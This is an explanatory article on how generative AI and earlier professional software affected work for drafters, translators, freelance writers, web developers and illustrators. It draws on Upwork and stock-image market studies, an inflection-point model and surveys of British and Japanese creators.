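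CAD can let a firm do without a drafter even if it makes the architect only moderately fast at drafting. At 2025 median pay, an architect costs about $48 an hour and a drafter about $33, excluding overheads. Suppose a set of drawings takes a drafter five hours, and the architect spends one more hour briefing the drafter and checking the result. The drawings then cost about $211. If CAD lets the architect make them alone in four hours, they cost about $191 and no briefing is needed.

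In this example the architect now spends four hours on the drawings instead of one. The tool has eliminated the drafter's work but left the architect less time for everything else, so the firm may have to hire another architect. This is one way an expert occupation can grow after taking over supporting work, even if customers don't order more buildings. It also means that people who assist experts can lose their work even when a tool makes the experts only slightly more productive, which is the size of gain the 2022 argument predicted for artists.

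### Losing work to an expert and losing it to a client

Bessen looked for the same pattern across US occupations from 1980 to 2013. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's own use of computers was associated with employment growth of about 1.7% a year. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, which reduced the net figure to 0.45% a year. Employment tended to grow in well-paid jobs and shrink in low-paid ones. A summary of the research describes "humans using machines to replace other humans", as quoted in the blog post *How computer automation affects* (2016).

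These are correlations, and industries that bought many computers may have differed in other ways. Counting jobs by title also misses changes in what people do under the same title, as when a secretary stops typing letters and starts organising conferences. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) used the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 to measure the decline of routine tasks, in the economists' sense. Changes within occupations contributed at least as much to that decline as the movement of workers between occupations.

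Still, in all three cases, tools that helped professionals also displaced other workers. Designers, accountants and architects used software to do work they had previously passed to someone else, and the people who had done that work lost jobs. How many jobs were lost for this reason alone is uncertain, particularly among accounting clerks.

Clients took over some of the work too. The Bureau's handbook describes printers' customers who did their own typesetting and page layout, and office workers who formatted their own newsletters. Pocket's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* recounts that Bricklin's teachers at Harvard could not see why managers would want to do their own spreadsheet work when they had secretaries, accountants and a data-processing department to do it.

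Bessen distinguishes such self-service from automation. An airline ticket kiosk moves work from the agent to the traveller and may not reduce the total. With desktop publishing, printers' customers likewise had to learn a program and lay out their newsletters themselves, and many must have decided it was easier to keep paying someone else to do it.

Image generators take much less learning than desktop publishing, spreadsheets or computer-aided design, which makes them a more serious threat to professionals than any of those tools. Desktop publishing let designers stop using typesetters, but their clients still needed designers. A client who can order a finished picture from an image generator may not need an illustrator or anyone the illustrator would have hired.

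Cheaper calculation led clients to ask for more analysis, and they paid accountants to provide it. But if cheaper pictures lead clients to want more pictures, and they generate the extra ones themselves, illustrators earn nothing from the increase. Workers also have fewer jobs to move into. Desktop publishing needed operators, and typesetters already knew a good deal about type, whereas a commission-style system needs no skilled operator.

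People can adopt AI that delivers finished work faster than they adopted earlier professional software. Much drafting was still manual in 1992 because CAD systems were expensive and offices had trouble reorganising around them. A self-published author can get a cover from AI without buying an expensive system or reorganising an office.

Some people are exposed to both kinds of loss. Bautista, who made the flames for Friedlander's cover, could have lost that job if Friedlander had used a generator to make them, or if the author had generated the whole cover instead of hiring Friedlander.

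## Freelance writing and design jobs after ChatGPT and image generators

Online freelance marketplaces record what clients did once they could order text and pictures from AI. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a brief describing the job, the skills required, the expected result and the timeline. Freelancers send proposals, and the client hires one. Most of the jobs are fairly small, so a client who decides to use AI can skip posting the next job and doesn't have to dismiss anyone. Xiang Hui, who studied Upwork with two colleagues, says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that "there is little friction in this marketplace."

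The release dates are also clear, so researchers can compare jobs and earnings before and after each one. OpenAI presented DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney followed in July. ChatGPT, which writes text and code in answer to a typed request, came out on 30 November. The results may not carry over to ordinary employment, because freelance marketplaces cover only a small part of the labour market and leave out most work that people do in teams or firms, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). However, the 2022 argument was about commissioned work, which is nearly all that these sites sell.

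### How much work clients stopped ordering

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders took each month fell by 2%, and their earnings fell by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations.

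Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $200 a month. If people in the comparison group still earned $200 after ChatGPT, a 5.2% loss would leave a writer with about $190. If their earnings had risen to $220, the same 5.2% loss would leave the writer with about $209, which is more than before.

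The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but Hui and colleagues found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the release. To check whether the loss was seasonal, they also compared the affected freelancers with themselves a year earlier, and still found a loss. The comparison group probably lost some work to ChatGPT too, in which case the true loss is larger than the estimate.

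The 2% figure also understates the decline. Most freelancers start no job in most months, so Hui and colleagues used a transformation that works like a logarithm but can handle zeros. When most values are zero, the result is not a true percentage. The researchers also report that the chance of starting any job in a month fell by about 10% of its earlier level, and that freelancers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Multiplying what remains after each decline gives 0.90 × 0.953, or about 0.86 of the earlier number of jobs, so writers probably lost roughly 14% of their jobs.

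For designers, image editors and artists, the same method gives a 2.1% drop in jobs and a 5.2% drop in earnings after image generators appeared. The comparison is more reliable here because image generators are of little use to workers such as bookkeepers.

Counts of job posts show larger falls. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) analyses 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% compared with posts for manual-skill work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators arrived. The Decoder, a technology news site, breaks down the writing and coding result into falls of 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

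The fall in writing fits the 2022 argument well. A client can quickly judge whether a product description is good enough, and a dull sentence does little harm. But job posts for software fell at least as much as posts for pictures, contrary to the expectation that artists would lose work long before programmers. Some of the software posts may have been for short scripts, which ChatGPT could already write in 2023 and which a client could test by running them. Technology companies were also cutting staff at the time, and comparing software posts with posts for manual work does not remove the effect of a slump in software.

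*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) grouped about three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 by the skills required, and compared demand after ChatGPT with the trend expected without it. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, was 20 to 50% lower than that trend, and it fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Such jobs are probably easier to describe completely in a prompt, and a client risks less time by trying ChatGPT first.

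Teutloff and colleagues also found that total demand on the platform grew, with all the growth in work that ChatGPT either did not affect or made more useful. Demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%, and demand for AI chatbot developers nearly tripled. Yet even in fields that AI complemented, clients wanted fewer novices. A laid-off copywriter could not easily take one of the new jobs, because most required experience in a different trade.

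Demirci and colleagues report that in the fields that shrank, the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if clients stop posting $30 jobs and keep posting $300 ones. More freelancers also competed for each job. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research suggesting that freelancers take part less when earnings fall. This should have reduced the competition, but evidently too few left, or they left too slowly.

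### Translators, web developers and the inflection point

Better AI can help a freelancer for a while and then start to replace them. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) models how this could happen. In the model, AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job. If a job takes the freelancer an amount *c* of time and effort without AI, it takes (1 − *a*) × *c* with it. But clients can use AI too, so the most any client would pay, *S*(*a*), falls as AI improves.

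The model has n identical freelancers, and each decides how many jobs to take on, knowing that more work on the market lowers the price. Each freelancer's number of jobs, q, then comes out as

q = (S(a) − (1 − a) × c) / (b × (n + 1))

where b measures how quickly the price drops as freelancers offer more work. A small improvement in AI increases q if it cuts the freelancer's costs by more than it cuts what clients will pay. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients turn to AI slowly at first and then faster, as word spreads and specialised software appears. There is then one level of AI, the *inflection point*, at which the two effects are equal. Below it, every improvement brings freelancers more work and profit. Above it, every improvement takes work away.

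For example, suppose a job costs a freelancer $60 without AI, and the most any client would pay is 100 − 80a² dollars, where a is the share of tasks AI can do. The inflection point is then at a = 0.375, when each freelancer has 28% more jobs than before AI. At 75%, the number of jobs per freelancer is back to its pre-AI level, and at 100% it is half that level.

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on translators and web developers. In 2023, ChatGPT could do most of a typical translation but could only help with parts of a website. Using data from a popular freelance platform, they compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. They matched each group with similar freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT was of little use. Relative to these matched freelancers, translators took 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, while web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5%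 more.

The earnings figures are much less certain than they look. They include months with no work, so a developer who goes from no job to one job shows an enormous rise in earnings, and the 66.5% gain partly reflects more developers finding any work. A different method of building the comparison group put the developers' gain at about 23% and the translators' loss at about 15%.

The comparison with construction designers also seems to make other freelancers' results look better than they were. Qiao and colleagues extended the test to 11 more markets, and photographers did best, with about 24% more jobs. ChatGPT probably didn't help photographers more than anyone else. It is more likely that construction designers were losing work for some other reason, or that demand for photography was growing anyway. Some of the web developers' gain may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. The losses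 in translation and writing are more convincing, since they appear even against this weak comparison group. The total number of writing jobs that clients filled fell by about 24%, not far from Demirci and colleagues' 30%.

The two studies had conflicting results for software. Demirci and colleagues found fewer posts, while Qiao and colleagues found more jobs for web developers. Both could be right, because Qiao and colleagues followed only developers who had already found work before ChatGPT and could not count all the web jobs on the platform. If clients posted fewer jobs but gave more of them to established developers, newcomers would have lost work. That would fit the fall in demand for novices, but neither study tested it.

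According to the model, a market that has passed its inflection point can't recover as AI improves further. Qiao and colleagues tested this using OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Translation and writing lost work after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4. Information security, financial planning, customer service and contract law went from gains to losses, and no market went from losses to gains.

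This is weak support. Only three of the 13 markets had lost work after the first release, so only three could have recovered. Four markets turned from gains to losses, but the second change was too small to distinguish from zero in customer service and contract law, and only weakly significant in the other two. The data also cover only about two and a half months when the first version of ChatGPT was the newest. The model does explain why one product could help web developers and hurt translators, but, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't predict where the inflection point lies for any occupation.

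### Translators had machine drafts long before ChatGPT

Translation offers a much longer record. Google released its translation service in 2006 and a mobile app in 2010, and professional translators were soon working with machine drafts. Correcting these drafts is called *post-editing*. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how post-editing went from an unusual task to a central one in the language industry, and how clients pay less for it than for a new translation.

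In many post-editing jobs, the client has already ordered the translation from a machine and is hiring a translator to check it. The machine can still look like the translator's tool, because a skilled person does the work. The rate is lower on the assumption that checking is easier than translating. But checking fluent text can be harder, because a sentence can read smoothly and still be mistranslated, so the translator has to compare every line with the original. The translator may therefore save little time and still receive the lower rate.

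For years, the number of translators did not clearly show that their jobs were at risk. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. The report relied on data that ended three years before ChatGPT's release. Lightcast, which sells data on job advertisements, had supplied those figures for the OECD study *Not lost in translation*, which covers ten countries from 2015 to 2019.

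A stable number of postings can also hide jobs that were never created. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate at different rates. The full study, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, covers 695 local labour markets after 2010 and finds that translator employment did worse where more people used the app. In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Areas with many Google Translate users could differ in other ways, but the result held in several checks for this.

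*Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* found a similar effect on a major freelance platform when Google switched to neural networks for translation in 2016. Transactions fell considerably in the languages the new system covered, and standardised translations fell more than creative ones. This is some of the best evidence that AI replaces routine commissions first, because clients were buying both kinds of work from the same occupation, on the same site, when the same technology arrived.

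More recently, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that the number of US translators had dropped markedly over five years and that their share of all employment was almost 20% below its peak.

This history only partly fits the inflection-point model. In the 2010s, machine translation helped professionals get through more work while already slowing the growth of their occupation. Agencies gave translators machine drafts, while people who needed to read a menu or an email used the same software instead of hiring a translator. The model allows for both effects but predicts only which is larger. A translator whose clients only wanted to understand an email could lose them long before the occupation as a whole began to shrink.

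### Why high ratings did not protect freelancers

Hui and colleagues found no sign that the best freelancers lost the least, although that would be expected if AI takes routine work first. They compared freelancers by number of past jobs, past earnings, success rate, hourly rate, the experience level past clients had asked for, and whether they had Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these measures was associated with smaller losses, and most of the estimates point towards larger losses for better freelancers, particularly those with higher past earnings.

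Hui and colleagues call the evidence for larger losses among high-quality freelancers "suggestive", and many of their estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Hui goes further and describes high-quality freelancers as "losing out more than anyone else". Qiao and colleagues also found larger losses among experienced translators, who took about 14% fewer jobs, while less experienced translators took 4% fewer. They found no difference by experience among web developers.

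Part of the gap may come from the way both studies measure losses. Suppose one freelancer finds work in half of all months and another in one month out of 20, and AI takes away a tenth of each person's jobs. The busy freelancer loses a job every 20 months and the other loses one every 200 months. A measure that averages over all months, including those without work, therefore shows a loss about ten times as large for the busy freelancer. Freelancers with many past jobs or high past earnings are usually the busy ones, so they would appear to lose more even if AI took the same share of everyone's jobs. This makes it doubtful that top freelancers lost a larger share of their work, but it doesn't suggest that their quality protected them.

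Hui and colleagues suggest three other explanations but can't separate them with their data. The simplest is that better freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived. A client who pays $500 for an article saves far more by switching to ChatGPT than one who pays $50, and spends about the same time writing prompts and checking the output. If both articles only have to be good enough, the more expensive writer should lose the client first. The cost comparison in the 2022 argument therefore predicts heavy losses for highly paid people who do ordinary work.

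Another possibility is that highly rated freelancers were doing jobs that AI replaced more easily. A badge and good reviews show that past clients were satisfied, but not how hard the work was. A writer can earn a five-star rating by delivering 200 clear product descriptions on time. The level of experience that clients asked for is a better measure of difficulty. Jobs that asked for more experience weren't protected either, which counts against a simple version of the idea that AI replaces routine work first. But clients choose that level when they post a job, and some may ask for an expert just to be safe.

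The remaining suggestion is that weaker freelancers used AI more, or gained more from it, and so caught up with the better ones. Qiao and colleagues make a related point: if ChatGPT translates well enough, clients have less reason to prefer experienced translators, who then lose the larger market share that experience used to bring. They also raise the possibility that experienced translators anticipated this and moved elsewhere. In that case, some of the measured loss came from people choosing to leave. That may have been a good choice, but neither study has data on what people earn elsewhere.

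The falling demand for novices is consistent with these findings because it comes from fields that AI complements, such as machine learning, where clients need someone who can do what ChatGPT can't. In writing, articles became cheap, and skill was worth less to clients who didn't need a better one. Experience thus appears to have protected freelancers only when the job required it.

### Freelance work in 2025 and 2026

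The studies of ChatGPT's release end in 2023, when it could write an article but not reliably build a website. A newer study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), compares what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Its researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both like to show that freelancers still have a place alongside AI, but the study gives detailed figures on how demand has changed.

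| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change since first half of 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 7.81% | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 |
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 |

Web development's share fell the most, by 1.98 percentage points. Content writing lost fewer points, but its share was already small and fell by about 31% in a single year. Art and illustration lost about 11% of its share, and graphic design only about 1%. Graphic designers may have lost their easiest commissions earlier, or clients may still need someone who can fit a picture into a finished brochure.

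These are shares of all posts, so they don't show how many jobs there were. Chin and colleagues mention that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall in the two years after early 2023, so the overall number was falling too. A type of work that gained share may have shrunk more slowly than the rest. Shares also don't show whether AI could do the jobs that clients still post. Tests of AI agents on freelance projects measure this directly.

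Web developers seemed to benefit from ChatGPT in 2023, but by 2026 their work was losing share faster than any other kind. The inflection-point model would predict this for an occupation that AI first helped and then began to replace. Yet mobile development, which is also programming, gained the most. Perhaps clients can now get a simple website from AI but still need help to finish an app and get it into a store. Software testing gained 0.58 points, which would make sense if clients were producing more code that someone had to check. These explanations are guesses, because the figures don't include clients' reasons for posting jobs.

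Chin and colleagues looked for a link with AI use by comparing the shares of ChatGPT conversations and Upwork posts in early 2023 for 63 types of work. For 43 types, the result was consistent with ChatGPT replacing freelancers, because work that was more common in ChatGPT than on Upwork lost share on Upwork, or work that was less common in ChatGPT gained it. Of the other 20, 14 were less common in ChatGPT but lost share, and six were more common but gained share. Customer service, for example, made up 6.5% of conversations and 1.2% of posts, yet its share of Upwork posts grew slightly. People may ask ChatGPT for help with a complaint without replacing anyone who used to handle complaints.

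Some clients now hire freelancers specifically for work that involves AI. Their posts offer fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts for the same kind of work in the same month, but hourly rates only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers on hourly contracts also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the larger budgets seem to pay for larger projects rather than much higher hourly rates. Among these posts, video production and marketing campaigns gained share, while AI-written content, which clients can easily get without a freelancer, lost share.

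Freelancers often use AI while losing work to it. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both. Eleven of those 16 thought it was mainly replacing someone else, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or workers in another field. One web developer, for instance, worried about designers and writers but thought web work was still in high demand.

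The interviews describe a fall in pay that a count of job posts would miss. Sajjad Hossain, a student who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, recalled an informal rule among freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025, people were charging one to three dollars. Hossain blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. When another freelancer, Israt Jahan, asked clients why they offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." If a freelancer accepts such an offer, the job still appears in the data as a normal commission, but at a lower price.

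Hasan calls this the "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls. Qiao and colleagues' model has a similar effect. In the example above, with nine competing freelancers, the price of a job drops from $64 to about $43 by the inflection point. Each freelancer completes 28% more jobs but earns about 15% less. In the model, they are still better off because each job takes much less time and effort, but someone who has to support a family may need the money more than the spare time.

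Most of the 30 freelancers were students, and Hasan found them through personal contacts and Facebook groups. Only three spoke directly about pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their rates. The interviews therefore can't show how common the adoption bind is, but they suggest how clients divide a job between AI and a person. The designer Lamia Siddiqua received AI-generated ideas as briefs and had to redo them. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, described clients who built 60 to 70% of a program with AI, got stuck, and then needed a fairly senior developer to finish it. A beginner could once have earned money and experience doing the part the client now does with AI.

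## Illustrators: the commissions lost and the tools professionals want

Job posts for image creation fell 17% on one freelance platform after image generators appeared, but many illustrators get their work directly from publishers, magazines and companies. Nobody counts the commissions that a client considers but never places, so the main evidence about these lost commissions comes from illustrators.

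### What British illustrators report

In a 2026 survey of British illustrators by the Association of Illustrators (AOI), 46% of the 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose to use AI (Corrêa de Brito, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, 2026). The figure for 2025 was 32%, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. In a separate Society of Authors survey in January 2024, 26% of illustrators had lost work to AI (SmarterArticles, *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo*, 2026).

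Among the 2026 respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the past 12 months, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. The middle estimate was between £2,500 and £5,000. For 2025, SmarterArticles gives an average loss of £9,262. If losses were spread in a similar way that year, a few very large ones pulled up the average and most illustrators lost much less. All these figures are illustrators' own estimates of what they would have earned, and they can miss some lost work, because an illustrator may find out that a regular client used AI instead but not that a stranger decided against getting in touch.

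More than half of all respondents earned less from illustration than a year earlier, and 22% of that group lost over half of their illustration income. The AOI warns against blaming AI for the whole decline, since the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

The survey can't show what share of all British illustrators have lost work. The Association of Illustrators opened its questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, to illustrators across the UK and asked people to share it with agents, teachers and graduates. The association welcomed answers from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but it also told them that AI was changing their industry and that the association would use the results in campaigning. Someone who has just lost a commission has more reason to fill in a ten-minute form, but people who have already given up illustration are less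 likely to see it.

The result also depends on which illustrators respond. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure was 46%, so the first group must have made up about 42% of respondents. If they had made up half that share, the overall figure would have been 41%, so some of the rise since 2025 could come from a change in who answered. The question also seems to cover work lost at any time, in which case the share can keep rising even if clients switch to AI more slowly.

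People can lose some work to AI without earning less overall. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, which about 600 of an estimated 3,000 members answered. Although 58% had lost work to AI, respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. A photographer can lose one job and find a better-paid one. The survey may also have missed photographers who were doing badly and had let their membership lapse.

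### Which pictures clients stop ordering

If the 2022 argument is right, illustrators should lose commissions with loose briefs first. One illustrator told Creative Boom that people used to ask him regularly about album covers, merchandise and beer labels, but the past year had been "a ghost town". Some of these clients may have been happy with any attractive picture, but shrinking budgets could also explain the drop in enquiries.

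Better evidence comes from Pixiv, a large site where artists post anime- and manga-style pictures. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who were already on the site when a prominent image generator came out and who did not make AI their main tool. After the launch, illustrators posted significantly fewer pictures, while comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for a consistent style across the pictures in a comic, which is similar to the commenter Bezzi's point that *Magic* cards have to fit together. Even so, according to Corrêa de Brito, comic artists in the British survey had lost jobs to AI and had also taken jobs redrawing or refining its pictures.

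The Pixiv study gives less support to Bezzi's other expectation, that established characters would protect artists. Illustrators cut their uploads more if they drew characters from series, such as *Pokémon*, that AI users had flooded with pictures. A generator has probably learned from thousands of pictures of a famous character, but few or none of a minor character in a card game. Clients may therefore need an illustrator more for a character they invented than for a familiar one, at least if they ignore the rights of the familiar character's owner. However, people post on Pixiv for many reasons, so a fall in uploads does not necessarily mean a fall in paid work.

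### A marketplace that began selling AI images

A stock image is a ready-made picture that buyers can license for an article or an advertisement without writing a brief. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car can usually choose among many. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites. In December 2022, the site began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but it still banned them from content featuring real brands, mainly because of copyright.

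This let Goldberg and Lam use difference-in-differences. They compared images for search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images could now compete, with images for brands such as Starbucks, where AI images could not. Their data cover 1,841 search terms, including 395 brands, and about 3.3 million images from 62,000 artists. They counted an image as sold if anyone had ever bought it.

All images on the site cost the same, and the artist gets a third of the net price. If a buyer pays $30 a month for ten images, the artist earns $1 per image. AI could therefore affect human artists on the site only by taking their sales, not by driving down prices. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same policy change, some of them very different.

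| Outcome after the site admitted AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −23% | −29% |
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | about 800 fewer a month | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | substantial fall | −28% |

By the 2026 estimates, for every 100 images artists would have sold without the new policy, they sold 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Buyers bought many more images overall but fewer made without AI. Some artists who had worked without AI may have switched to it rather than left the market.

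The money from the extra sales went to people who had a role in making the pictures, by generating, choosing, labeling and uploading them. Goldberg and Lam think buyers on this site are less likely to generate their own pictures because they value its reliable sourcing and copyright protection. Using the site also saves them the time it takes to write prompts.

Legal risk seems to matter in another way too, because AI-generated pictures are safer to buy when they don't show people. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's permission, which can be harder to get for a face that AI has generated. Goldberg and Lam found that human artists cut back considerably more in markets for pictures without people, such as landscapes.

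Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on earlier images and sales to predict from a picture's content whether it would sell. In the newer estimates, the quality of pictures made without AI rose by 2%, probably because the artists who left were those whose pictures sold worst. But on Upwork, high ratings did not protect freelancers. Prices may explain the difference, because better Upwork freelancers usually charge more, while on the stock-image site a good photograph costs no more than a bad AI picture.

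Brand images are an imperfect comparison. The two markets had followed similar trends before the change, but buyers bought 82% of new brand images and only 24% of the others. Some artists may also have switched from subjects like tennis balls to brands like Starbucks, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. The size of the effects is uncertain, but in both sets of estimates total sales grew while human artists lost sales.

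### Why a text box suits the client

The stock-image estimates conflict on whether AI lets each artist produce more. In the 2026 figures, the number of images grew faster than the number of artists, so the average active artist uploaded about 1.6 times as many images as before. In the 2025 figures, the average artist uploaded slightly fewer. Either way, stock artists can upload anything that might sell, while a commissioned illustrator has to produce a particular picture.

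Writing in The Conversation, the artist and computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal argues that text prompts make it harder for artists to get the picture they want. A casual user might be happy with whatever appears, but an artist often has a composition, lighting and shading in mind. Elgammal says visual artists think in remembered images, photographs and other art rather than in words. To use a generator, they must describe their picture in words and hope that the model produces the same picture from the description.

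Elgammal also blames the captions the models were trained on. People who post pictures online rarely describe everything in them, because viewers can see the picture. Instead, they name the photographer, the camera or the software. The words that produce the right lighting may therefore not describe lighting at all, and the artist has to find them by trial and error. This is harder because the generator starts from a different random image each time, so two people using the same prompt will probably get different pictures.

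A simple calculation shows why this bothers artists more than clients. Suppose an artist cares about five features of a picture, such as the pose and the direction of the light, and each new picture has a one-in-three chance of getting any given feature right. A client who cares about only one feature needs three attempts on average, while an artist who wants all five in the same picture needs 243 (3⁵). If the artist could keep the features that the first picture got right and work on the others one at a time, the average would fall to 11, including the first picture. Real features are not independent, but the example suggests why better editing tools can help an artist more than a faster generator would.

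Elgammal's company, Playform AI, surveyed more than 500 artists, photographers and designers who had used generators such as DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Forty-six per cent found them very useful, 32% found them somewhat useful but could not fit them into their work, and 22% did not find them useful. Respondents rated their control over the results between 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Half found the pictures interesting but not good enough to use in their practice. Only 7% expected AI to have a negative effect on their work. Playform is itself an AI art platform, so Elgammal had a commercial reason to point out the faults of other generators, but no obvious reason to make artists seem hostile to AI.

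Elgammal accepts that newer generators will give artists more control, but considers their reliance on language a basic limitation. That is a fair objection to tools controlled only by text, but an artist can also give a generator a rough sketch to follow or mark the part of a picture that should change. Photoshop's newer assistant also avoids some of the problem by leaving each of its edits adjustable.

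Some professionals go further and build their own sequence of steps in a *node-based* program such as ComfyUI. Each node is a box that does one thing, such as reading a sketch, generating a picture from it or enlarging the result, and the user draws lines to connect them. If the lighting is wrong, the user can change the box that controls it and run the sequence again with the other settings unchanged. A studio can save the sequence and use it for a series of pictures. Such a program can take a long time to learn and set up, which may be worthwhile for someone who makes pictures every day but not for a shop owner who needs one poster. The tool that gives artists the most control is therefore unlikely to be the one clients use instead of hiring an artist.

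### Artists and laypeople with the same generator

In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, artists using text prompts got closer copies and more unusual creative images than laypeople did. Artists can therefore put at least some of their skill into words, so a text box may suit them better than Elgammal suggests.

The artists had worked in visual art for 22.4 years on average. Each participant practised twice, then copied four reference pictures and made four pictures as different as possible from a reference. To compare two pictures, the researchers used a model that turns each one into a long list of numbers, and calculated

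similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for the reference picture and the new one, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, as they would for identical pictures. Higher similarity is better in the copying task but worse in the creative task. The main comparison covered all the pictures a prompt produced, not only the one the participant picked, so it tested how well people described what they wanted rather than how well they chose among the pictures.

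Several other differences between the groups could have helped the artists. They rated their experience with AI at 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.04 for the laypeople, although the analysis took this into account. The researchers recruited the artists mainly through their own professional contacts and the laypeople through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone was offered €3.75, but 22% of the artists turned it down because they were more interested in the research, so the artists may have tried harder. The session took only 18 minutes on average, or about two minutes per picture, while Midjourney users such as Jason Allen spent hours refining one.

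The experiment suggests that artists are better than laypeople at ordering pictures from a machine. It doesn't show that the machine makes artists faster, because none of them made the same picture with a pencil or in Photoshop. Elgammal could still be right that typing prompts wastes much of their skill. A client might not need to hire an artist to write prompts, since GPT-4o wrote them about as well as the artists did.

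### Artists who use AI and artists who refuse

Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports that over half of creative professionals were using AI anyway, and that use was more common among people who could "afford to take the risk". May (2026), in *The state of the creative industry 2026*, describes creative professionals as exhausted, anxious and using AI tools they don't trust.

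Surveys from companies that sell such tools are more positive about AI. In Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026), the largest group, 41% of respondents, were open to AI but not fully convinced. Most of this group used it at least once a week and only 25% used it daily, but 86% said it had been good for their work. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) combines a survey of 1,433 creative workers with American job postings, and concludes that AI has led to "redistribution rather than replacement". Postings for creative professionals had risen over six months, but that is a short period, and job postings mostly miss freelance illustrators, who lose commissions rather than jobs.

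"Good for my work" also doesn't necessarily mean faster or better paid. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, by the economist Christos Makridis, reports signs that creative work is being reorganised into more rounds of revision and more output, possibly with longer hours before pay catches up. Computer-aided design had a similar effect on drafters. An illustrator who can produce ten ideas in an hour may end up showing the client all ten for the fee that used to cover three.

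Illustrators have little to gain from faster tools if fewer clients want to hire them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports on a spring 2026 survey of about 300 Japanese creators, including illustrators and designers. Twenty-two per cent had earned less in the past year because of generative AI, mostly through fewer orders from companies. This figure can't be compared directly with the 46% in Britain, because someone can lose a commission without earning less over the year.

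Many artists who refuse to use AI object to how companies built it, and better controls would not change their minds. In the AOI survey, 98% of respondents wanted AI companies to get permission before training on protected pictures. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, called AI pictures "a breach of copyright" in a BBC interview and said they lost their charm next to hand-drawn originals. A well-known illustrator like Scheffler can refuse to use AI because publishers want his drawings in particular, but someone who draws beer labels may not have that choice.

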